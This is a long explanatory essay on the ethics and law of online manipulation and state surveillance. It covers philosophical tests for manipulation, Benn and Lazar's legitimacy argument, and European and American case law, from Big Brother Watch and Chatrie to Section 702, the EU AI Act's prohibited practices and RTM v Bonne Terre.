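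A graphic film about the dangers of texting while driving is a difficult case for Sunstein because it works through fear and may tell drivers nothing new, yet few people object to it. Sunstein could answer that the film still respects drivers, but then the judgment depends on what counts as respect, and people who disagree about the pension will disagree about that too. Klenk similarly objects that an earlier version of Sunstein's account relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the worst cases.

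| Test | Pension default | Advert at a low moment | One-sided chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation if the letter is clear | Manipulation, unless the person knows why it appeared | Manipulation if it poses as neutral |
| Indifference to showing reasons (Klenk) | Manipulation, but perhaps permissible | Manipulation | Manipulation if the company chose the arguments only for their effect |
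| Leading someone into a mistake (Noggle) | Not manipulation if the employer believes in saving | Manipulation for the skin cream, but not for a helpline | Manipulation if the company wants people to be overconfident |
| Not respecting deliberation (Sunstein) | Not manipulation if leaving is easy | Manipulation | Manipulation, unless it admits to taking a side |

The skin cream advert fails all four tests. The disagreement about the pension is partly about wording, since Klenk calls it manipulation but may well permit it. The chatbot is the most useful case for an investigator because the answer depends on checkable facts, such as what it tells users about itself and how the company selected its arguments.

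### When a program does the choosing

Most definitions of manipulation assume that somebody intends to influence somebody else. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, quote the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of someone apologising for manipulating a friend but saying they didn't mean to. The apology sounds odd because people normally think of manipulation as deliberate.

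But automated testing can select a page that hides the delivery charge without anybody intending to mislead customers. Some philosophers say that the program doesn't manipulate because it has no intentions, while others drop intention from the definition of manipulation. Others say that the program exerts a "manipulation-like" influence, or blame designers who didn't take enough care.

The last answer seems the most convincing. Baron herself argues that someone can manipulate by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. A driver who never meant to hit anyone is still at fault for not looking. Similarly, a company may not foresee which design its program will select, but it chooses the goal and sees the results. Once complaints show that customers miss the delivery charge, keeping the design is a decision. The company's intention still affects how much blame it deserves, but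 a regulator doesn't need to prove intention before asking the company to change the page.

### Comparing the wrongs

Manipulation is not always wrong overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a friend who manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Many people would accept the manipulation in both cases, though it would be better to find another way.

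When manipulation is wrong, the usual explanation is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own. The philosopher Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that they welcome some manipulation, for example in courtship. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, replies in effect that the victim's making the choice is the problem, because the manipulator uses the victim's own reasoning as a tool.

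*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds that manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about those people's lives. This argument is weaker when a platform has ten years of data on someone. But that data mostly records what people click, which is a poor guide to what they would approve of afterwards.

Surveillance can wrong people without changing anything they do. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, compare it to cutting off some of a sleeping person's hair for somebody else's benefit. This wrongs the person even if they never notice, because it is their body and nobody asked them. Benn and Lazar think people have a similar claim to some space where others can't observe them. Surveillance also gives watchers arbitrary power. Uber's former chief executive liked to show off "God View", a display of where every Uber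 user was. He could follow any user whenever he liked, and even users he never followed were subject to that power.

| | Surveillance | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the person loses | Privacy, and the freedom to act without fear | Control over how they make a decision |
| When the wrong begins | When somebody can observe them without proper limits | When somebody tries to manipulate them |
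| What makes it worse | Penalties, errors and arbitrary choice of targets | A high chance of success and a harmful choice |
| How the powerful side gains | It can threaten or punish people | It can exploit what it knows about their weaknesses |
| What society loses | Open dissent | Trust that other citizens think for themselves |

The last kind of harm doesn't require much successful manipulation. Benn and Lazar ask readers to imagine that some of their fellow citizens might be Cylons, the centrally controlled robots from *Battlestar Galactica* that look human. Even if there were hardly any Cylons, nobody could debate in good faith with people who might be under remote control. Exaggerated claims about manipulation can therefore cause some of the harm they describe, as the stories about Cambridge Analytica probably did.

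### Single interactions and the whole structure

Benn and Lazar argue that objections to how a company treats one person are weaker than objections to the system that millions of such interactions create. They apply this argument to three complaints.

The first is privacy. A record of someone's visit to a website is also a record about the website, so they doubt that the visitor alone should control it. Consent doesn't protect people much either, because if a fifth of users share their data, a company may be able to train a model that predicts things about everyone else. The stronger objection is that the business gives companies a constant incentive to record more of everyone's life.

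The second is exploitation, which Benn and Lazar define as using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would otherwise refuse. Swapping one person's data for a free service looks fair because that data is almost worthless alone, but the combined data of all users is extremely valuable, and the companies alone decide how to use it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google executives set the terms on which governments could use phone data to trace infections.

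The third is manipulation. Most targeted adverts are unlikely to change any one person's choice, and the choice is usually minor. But small effects can add up across a population, which Benn and Lazar call "stochastic manipulation". Their main concern is that it gives a few people power over everyone else.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the deepest problem is legitimacy, the right to hold this power. Companies' only claim to that right is that users consented, and individual consent is too weak to justify it. Handing the power to governments would be at least as dangerous, because states already have so much power over people. Benn and Lazar don't offer a solution.

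Their argument has a weak empirical step. They write that automated influence has "surely" played a significant part in recent political upheaval, but the experiments on the 2020 election found no detectable effect on opinions when Meta removed political adverts. The legitimacy objection can still hold, since platforms decide what billions of people see whether or not that changes their votes. But if the effects were negligible in every area of life, platforms would have little power to justify. There is stronger evidence that algorithms affect how long people spend on platforms and whom they follow, which suggests that platforms do have some power.

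Benn and Lazar also underestimate some individual complaints when they argue that an attempt at manipulation shows less disrespect if it is unlikely to work. Suppose a fraudster emails a million people and a hundred of them lose their savings. Each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, but those hundred people have as serious a complaint as someone the fraudster had picked out personally. Benn and Lazar accept that targeting depressed users may be unacceptable, but treat it as an extreme case.

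Legitimacy can't replace the other tests either. A parliament that requires pension enrolment after a public debate, and can repeal the law, has a better claim to steer workers than an employer who just prefers its own fund. But adverts that target sad people would still take advantage of them, even with the same parliament's approval.

### Three replies in defence of steering

Defenders of nudging point out that every design influences choice. A workplace pension form, for example, has to treat people who don't return it as either enrolled or not enrolled. Suppose 85% of workers end up in the scheme when they must opt out, and 50% when they must opt in. The outcome for about 35% of workers depends on the form, whichever one the employer uses, so it isn't fair to object that the form has an influence.

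The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument that influence is unavoidable with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival out of the door just before a job interview. Similarly, employers can't avoid influencing workers, but they still have to justify the direction of that influence, and they can reduce it by asking every worker to tick yes or no. The argument is therefore a good defence of the pension but a poor one of the advert, since the app doesn't have to show the advert at a sad moment.

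The second defence is that people like personalisation. Benn and Lazar agree that nobody could find much on the internet without it. But people who like the result may still dislike the method. Someone who enjoys the music an app recommends might object if they learned that it picks songs to keep them awake. Finding out whether people object requires telling them how the system works and then asking them.

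The writer Sarah Skwire suggests that some critics call a choice manipulated because they think nobody sensible would make it. Someone who dislikes fast food or betting should therefore judge manipulation by evidence of how the company influenced people, not by what they bought.

The third defence is that people are free to leave. Users can leave the video app, but leaving a service doesn't always undo its influence. People who switched off X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they already followed. Leaving may not prevent profiling either, because companies can make predictions from other people's data. For many people, the only complete escape would be to stop using the internet, which they need for work. An easy exit is good evidence against coercion, but it doesn't show that the company is fair to the people who stay.

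### Is it a new kind of power?

Critics have attacked Zuboff's sharp distinction between platforms and totalitarian states from two directions.

Some see data-driven steering as ordinary commerce. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the journalist Vance Packard accused advertisers of exploiting "hidden weaknesses and frailties", and a year later the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared them to demons who give people a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Defenders of advertising replied that such critics greatly overestimated its power, and Doctorow now makes a similar reply to Zuboff. Benn and Lazar also doubt that online adverts work much better than others, and suggest that platforms earn so much mainly because they monopolise people's attention.

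The commercial critics are probably right about the effect of a typical advert. But data-driven systems can run thousands of experiments a day and change the advert for each reader, which the advertisers Packard described could not do. The difference matters most for people with unusual weaknesses, whom advertisers had no way of finding with a billboard.

Others see platforms as an extension of surveillance. Benn and Lazar point to home doorbell cameras that pass recordings to the police, and argue that people would have been furious if a democratic government had tried to install so many cameras itself. The police searches of advertising data support this view. Somebody who takes Zuboff's distinction too literally could miss how quickly a state can obtain a company's records.

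Zuboff's claim that platforms are indifferent to what people believe is also too general. It fits a shop that only wants the sale, but a political campaign that runs a persuasive chatbot cares what people believe. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* makes the more practical criticism that "surveillance capitalism" is too broad a concept to identify particular abuses. Zuboff's distinction holds for the mechanism, since a recommendation has no penalty behind it, but not for the organisations involved or the data they use.

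### Questions to answer from evidence

Someone judging a real system can make progress without choosing between the philosophers, by finding out:

1. What happens when people learn how it works? Tell a random half of users why they are seeing an advert, default or argument, check that they understood, and compare the two halves. A large drop in the effect suggests that it depended on secrecy.
2. Which versions did the operator reject? Test records may show that it dropped a clearer page because the page sold less.
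3. Whose behaviour changes most? Look separately at children, people in debt and people in distress, and at the times when the system reaches them.
4. Do people stand by their choices? Check refunds, cancellations and complaints, and how many people opt out after a reminder a month later.
5. What does refusing cost? Count the steps, the time and the money, and list the services that people lose.
6. Who can change the system's goal, and who can make them change it? Look for published rules, complaints that led to changes, and an outside body with the power to intervene.

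## Applying the law on surveillance

State surveillance usually involves an identifiable official act, such as a minister signing a warrant, an officer adding a face to a watchlist, or an agency buying a licence for location data. A court can allow that act, forbid it or order officials to undo it. Behavioural steering rarely involves such a clear act for a court to review, because nobody at a video app, for example, decides to keep one particular viewer awake.

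### Six questions about an official act

In Europe, the questions come mainly from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it to 46 states. A court or oversight body can ask, in order:

1. Does a published law allow the measure, in enough detail for people to foresee when officials might use it?
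2. Does the measure serve a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime?
3. Is it necessary and proportionate? Would a less intrusive method work, and is the gain worth the intrusion?
4. Did somebody independent authorise it in advance?
5. Does somebody independent check afterwards how officials used it?
6. Can a person whom officials wronged get a remedy, such as deletion of the data or compensation?

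A surveillance measure with no legal basis is unlawful, however useful it is. Governments can almost always show that a measure has a legitimate aim, so many cases depend on whether it is necessary and proportionate. Suppose police want to find a bicycle thief. Scanning 400,000 faces at a station over a month might find him, but so might asking the shops that buy second-hand bicycles, and the theft is too minor to justify scanning so many people.

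### Two judgments from Strasbourg

After Edward Snowden's disclosures, journalists and campaign groups challenged the bulk interception of internet traffic by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided the process into four stages: collecting the traffic, searching it with terms such as email addresses, having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. It held that the intrusion grows at each stage, so safeguards have to cover the whole process.

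The judges accepted that a state may intercept in bulk to look for threats it doesn't yet know about, but found three faults in the British system. A minister, rather than someone independent, authorised the warrants. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms. Analysts needed no prior internal approval to use a term linked to an identifiable person. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling allowed far too much and warned that it opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe. By then Britain had passed a new law under which a judge must also approve a minister's warrant.

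The other case began in August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the underground a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that using facial recognition against a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody was not necessary in a democratic society.

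| Question | *Big Brother Watch* | *Glukhin* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, but with gaps in its safeguards | A law so broad that the judges strongly doubted it was good enough |
| Legitimate aim | Yes | Yes, preventing crime |
| Necessity and proportionality | Possible for bulk interception, but not with these safeguards | No |
| Prior authorisation | By a minister | The government pointed to none |
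| Later review | Strong, by an independent commissioner | The government pointed to none |
| Remedy | Strong, through a special tribunal | None in Russia; Strasbourg awarded €9,800 |

Good review and a good tribunal did not make up for weak authorisation in the British case. Glukhin's award was probably worth little in practice, because Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in 2022.

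### Phone locations in the United States

American courts first ask whether police carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If so, police normally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause and describe specifically what they will search. Most of the protection therefore comes from prior authorisation, and judges do not apply a separate proportionality test.

For decades, government lawyers relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who hand information to a company can no longer expect it to stay private. The Supreme Court had applied it to bank records and dialled phone numbers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to 127 days of phone-mast records, which the FBI had obtained without a warrant while investigating a series of robberies. The Court left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days of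 records would also count as a search.

The Supreme Court largely answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones that were inside an area on a map. The area was a circle with a 150-metre radius, and the period was one hour. Google first supplied locations without names, then two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, including places outside the circle, and finally the names of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery.

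On 29 June 2026, the Court held by six to three that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. Google's records were more revealing than the mast records in *Carpenter*. They placed a phone within about 20 metres, an average of 720 times a day, whereas the mast records placed it within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles, 101 times a day. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, but the majority held that a search needs no minimum amount of data. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on the location service. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, had likewise argued that the choice was voluntary and that Chatrie therefore had no Fourth Amendment right in the data. The majority noted that Google had repeatedly prompted users to switch the service on.

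The ruling does not ban police from getting these records (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). The justices also did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The trial judge had found that it plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but still refused to exclude the evidence because of an exception for officers who act in good faith. A defendant can therefore show that a search was illegal and still get no remedy.

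### Buying the same records

Police may not need a warrant to buy phone locations from a data broker. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers "Maybe" to whether the government can still do this after *Chatrie*, although he thinks the ruling drastically curtails the third-party doctrine.

Supporters of a warrant requirement can argue that advertising data can show the same visits to the same clinics and churches, and that people don't expect the police to see those visits, whether the police buy the data or get it by court order. Government lawyers can reply that a purchase forces nobody to hand over anything, and that police may buy what private customers can buy. They can add that the *Chatrie* majority compared Google's records to a personal journal, which is a poor description of a broker's file. The case for a warrant seems stronger, because paying a company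 does not change what its users expected. But agencies can keep buying the data until a court accepts that argument or Congress acts.

Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) treats these purchases as a way around *Carpenter*. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. Federal agencies can still usually avoid the question of prior authorisation by buying the data.

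### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. A special court that meets in secret approved the rules for up to a year at a time. In 2025 the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collected Americans' messages to those targets, and the FBI could search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

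Congress could not agree on whether to require a warrant under Section 702. In April 2026 it extended the law by ten days while members of both parties held out for a warrant rule (Guariglia, 2026, *Keep Pushing*). A later attempt at a temporary extension failed (ABC News, 2026, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

Collection continued anyway because orders already in force last until they expire, and companies still have to obey them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the programme can run until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. At the 2025 number of targets, that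 would mean about 1,400 orders per working day, so the agencies would have to drop most targets or find another legal basis. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order if necessary.

The FBI reports that its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was still 34% higher than the 5,518 searches in 2024, a rise that the intelligence agencies called slight in their own report. The true numbers may be much higher, according to Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme who testified to Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches.

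Defenders of warrantless searches of Section 702 data say no warrant is needed because the government already holds the data lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the searches to an FBI agent reading a suspect's tax returns without a warrant, and counts four surveillance court rulings in favour of this view. In February 2025, however, a federal judge in the Hasbajrami case became the first to rule that such searches can require a warrant. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the case was on appeal. The tax comparison is weak because taxpayers send their returns to the government, whereas the Americans whose messages were collected were writing to somebody else.

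By early December 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress took over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, predicted "a very different 702" if they waited (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant rule, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. Even that rule would protect only Americans, not Europeans whose email the agencies collect.

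### Faces and scores under the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which includes live facial recognition, except for three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
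- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, a country must first pass its own law permitting the practice. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. These conditions turn most of the six questions into a checklist, and a suspected shoplifter would not qualify as a target.

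The ban on real-time facial recognition does not cover searches of recorded footage. The Act classes these as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In spring 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition on people at banned gatherings, including Budapest Pride, where attending carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). That offence is not among those for which the Act permits real-time identification. Hungary's system matched still images, so its defenders could argue that it did not work in real time, but the Act's definition of real time includes short delays to prevent this kind of evasion.

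The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. It applies to AI systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. If software in a European city deducted points for traffic offences, the council could not legally refuse low scorers a nursery place. A bank can still judge a borrower by past repayments, because the data and the decision belong to the same context. The Act would not cover a list that clerks compile by hand, like the simplest blacklists in China, though other laws could forbid it.

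### Live facial recognition in Britain

Britain is outside the EU, and its police adopted live facial recognition without an Act of Parliament written for it. They rely on their general common-law powers and their own published policies, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Its policies lacked a sufficient legal basis because they left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, a concern that has continued because of false alerts in London. National police guidance followed in 2022, and in December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

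British police forces have much more freedom than EU forces to choose whom they look for. They also largely authorise their own deployments, since no judge has to approve them.

### Proving that somebody was watched

People can't easily challenge surveillance they don't know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The government argued that criminal defendants could bring challenges instead, since it had to tell them when it used evidence from Section 702 surveillance. One defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, got that notice only after he had pleaded guilty and gone to prison.

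The European Court of Human Rights is more lenient and can hear a complaint from somebody who might be a target under a secret surveillance law if national courts offer no effective remedy. In Glukhin's case, Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition or tell him about it. The judges accepted his claim that police had used it because the government gave no other explanation for how they had found him so quickly. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal also hears people who have no proof, but it usually tells unsuccessful applicants only that it has made no determination in their favour. That could mean that nobody watched them or that the surveillance was lawful.

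Sometimes the public cannot read the rules either. Senators asked the administration to publish the March 2026 order behind the current Section 702 collection within 15 days, but the order was still secret in December.

### The national security exemption

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors. If an intelligence service lends its face-matching system to police who are looking for burglars, the Act applies, but outsiders would struggle to find out. A government could also describe a protest movement as a security threat to keep the system that monitors it outside the Act.

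The European Convention on Human Rights has no exemption for national security. National security is one of the legitimate aims under Article 8, so a government that invokes it still has to show a legal basis, necessity and safeguards, as Britain had to in 2021. Whether a system is exempt therefore depends on which law is being applied.

### One suspect and a whole population

Warrants and proportionality tests developed around the search of one person's house or the tapping of one phone. A geofence search starts with everyone in a place and narrows to a suspect. Kerr argued that a warrant can still be particular enough if it sets tight limits on the time and area. Some judges disagree. Techdirt's *3rd party doctrine* reports that in August 2026 a second federal judge in Mississippi upheld the rejection of FBI warrants for "tower dumps", the records of every phone that connected to a mast,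 because the warrants could not meet the particularity requirement.

Section 702 has a similar problem even though each target is an individual. If each of the 349,823 targets exchanged messages with 50 other people, and no two targets shared a contact, the collection would include messages from about 17 million people who were not targets.

Proportionality can also miss the effect of scale. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that the brief intrusion on a passer-by was negligible and did not become weightier because many other people were scanned too. That is reasonable for each passer-by, whose data the system deleted almost at once. But a network of cameras gives the police a power over a city that is not apparent from any single scan, and judges who weigh each scan separately will never have to decide whether the police should have that power.

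## Applying the law on manipulation

When someone claims that a company steered them, a court has no warrant or watchlist to examine, so it must find another event to judge. In the best-documented British case, that event was a few clicks. The claimant, known in court as RTM to protect his identity, is a former problem gambler. In 2017 and 2018, Sky Betting and Gaming recorded how he bet, built a profile of him and sent him marketing emails, by his account about twice a day (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). He lost large sums and sued, arguing that the marketing had made him gamble more.

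The emails were visible to him, and he could have ignored them without penalty, so the case is a useful test of how far each law on manipulation goes.

### What the gambler agreed to

RTM relied on data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove it. Another is the company's "legitimate interests". Separate rules generally require consent for marketing emails and for cookies, the small files that websites use to track people.

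Sky Betting's evidence of consent was a series of clicks. When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he pressed "accept and close" on a cookie banner. A company record showed that he switched marketing on that year on 26 July, and the emails began two days later. In April 2018, after the company rewrote its forms for the GDPR, he scrolled through new terms and a privacy notice, ticked four boxes and kept his existing marketing preferences. He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the text go away.

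In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice found that he had not considered the question and that his gambling problem had impaired his freedom to choose. In her view, even a good consent form leaves a small risk that a particular customer has not really consented, and the company bears that risk.

In April 2026, the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned her decision (*RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, 2026). A court must now look at what the customer did, such as ticking a box, and at whether the company's forms and information allowed a free and informed choice. What the customer was thinking is irrelevant, and so is any vulnerability, even if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner had both accepted that vulnerability could matter in that situation.

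There is a good argument for this approach. Without it, a company that did everything right could still break the law and have no way of knowing, because no website can examine every visitor's state of mind. Lord Justice Warby also pointed out that the law usually holds adults to their deliberate decisions, even irrational ones, and that the High Court had not explained how impaired a choice must be before it stops counting. He thought closing gaps in the protection of gamblers was a job for the legislature.

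The argument is weaker for a company that studies its customers. Sky Betting built its profiles mainly from people's transactions, and records of what somebody stakes and loses are also useful for detecting compulsive gambling. A company in that position may know more about a customer's state of mind than a form could reveal, but under this test it can rely on the form.

The case isn't over. RTM also claims that Sky Betting used his data unfairly, and the Court of Appeal suggested that using a person's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that a condition had impaired the person's ability to choose. Sky Betting's barrister accepted that a gambling company can't rely on legitimate interests to market to someone it has reason to know is a problem gambler. In September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case. His grounds include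 whether consent has a subjective element.

If fairness comes to depend on what the company knew, claimants will have to prove that knowledge. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, a gambler who took his own life. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the judge refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports that the ruling also narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. The ruling concerns negligence, but judges may well reason about knowledge in a similar way in data protection cases.

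The objective test still rules out badly designed consent forms. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that leaving a pre-ticked box alone is not consent, and Sky Betting accepted that its early cookie banner was inadequate. Many companies would still fail the test. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of the 624 gambling sites licensed in Britain broke the GDPR. *Just 14% of UK Gambling Sites Are GDPR Compliant on Cookies* (Tupikova, 2026) adds that 24% of all the sites offered no way to reject cookies. Consent law can make those companies add a reject button, but it does much less for somebody like RTM, who, as the trial judge put it, may even have craved the marketing.

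### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act does not apply in Britain and did not exist in 2017, so suppose that a bookmaker in Dublin treats a customer today as Sky Betting treated RTM.

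The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets both bans, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts four formal conditions for the first ban and a fifth, the causal link, which the guidelines treat separately, and all five must hold for the ban to apply.

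| Condition | What a regulator has to show | The bookmaker's emails |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Somebody sold, supplied or used an AI system | Yes, if software learned from people's bets whom to email and when |
| Technique | The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful for an ordinary offer |
| Material distortion | The technique aimed to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, or had that effect, and led to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possible for somebody who gambles compulsively |
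| Significant harm | Serious physical, psychological or financial harm followed, or was reasonably likely | Probably, if the customer loses large sums |
| Causal link | A plausible connection runs from the technique through the decision to the harm | Plausible, if betting rises after the emails |

The bookmaker's best defence is that its technique was not manipulative. An email that offers a free £10 bet is open persuasion, and under the Act's recitals AI-based advertising is not harmful in itself if it complies with other laws, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out. Under the guidelines, however, a technique is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Software that learned to send the free bet within minutes of a heavy loss would be much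 closer to breaching the ban, though no court found that Sky Betting did this.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines do not require human intent to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". A program that discovers a manipulative technique by trial and error can therefore break the law even if nobody at the company wanted it to. The company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

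The concept of material distortion comes from EU consumer law, where a regulator has to prove only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a person's awareness of the technique is not a defence.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases than any other. In the experiment on sponsored books, few people could identify the titles the chatbot was promoting, so the technique might well count as deceptive. But a reader could lose at most the price of an e-book, so the ban would almost certainly not apply.

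The vulnerability ban helps the customer because it does not require a particular technique, but it covers only a closed list of vulnerabilities, which does not include loneliness, grief or low mood. A customer with a gambling disorder would be covered only if the disorder counts as a disability, which is arguable, or if the customer is in a specific social or economic situation, such as severe debt. An AI system that exploits somebody's grief could still fall under the first ban if it uses a manipulative technique.

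The Future of Privacy Forum describes the guidelines' examples of prohibited and permitted practices. The insurance example comes from the law firm Freshfields.

| Prohibited if the other conditions hold | Outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Images in a video that appear too briefly for anyone to notice | Advertising that appeals to emotion but is open and accurate |
| A toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges | A chatbot that gets facts wrong, if its provider has warned users that this can happen |
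| A support chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products | A music app that detects people's moods and suggests songs to suit them, without too much depressing material |
| Adverts for predatory loans aimed at people in poor postcodes | |
| Insurance software that charges people more by exploiting their low income | |

The left-hand column consists largely of cases that almost nobody would defend, and it omits ordinary engagement-driven feeds. The guidelines also treat compliance with data protection law as evidence that a practice isn't manipulative, which would let the bookmaker rely on its tick-boxes again.

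Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans have applied since February 2025, but accounts differ on when enforcement began. The Future of Privacy Forum dates it to August 2025, when the rules on fines took effect. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates it to August 2026 and adds that governments were still choosing enforcement authorities in May. Most governments at a meeting saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, largely because they had no experience of applying it. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined anyone for manipulation under the Act.

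National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that researchers expect this to produce uneven results across the EU.

### Platforms and addictive design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. A violation doesn't require significant harm, but the ban doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers.

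On a social network, for example, the GDPR covers a cookie banner with a hidden refusal button, and consumer law covers a false countdown for a paid subscription. Article 25 covers the remaining designs, which involve neither personal data nor a sale. One is a confusing form for reporting illegal posts, which the Commission provisionally found on Facebook and Instagram in October 2025. Another is X's blue tick, which once meant that X had verified an account but which anybody could later buy. The Commission fined X partly for that design in December 2025. The Dublin bookmaker is outside Article 25 because it sells its own bets and does not host users' posts.

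The Commission has used other parts of the Act against addictive design. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental health, and reduce them. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU.

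In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's main app broke the same rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of the service. TikTok rejected the finding.

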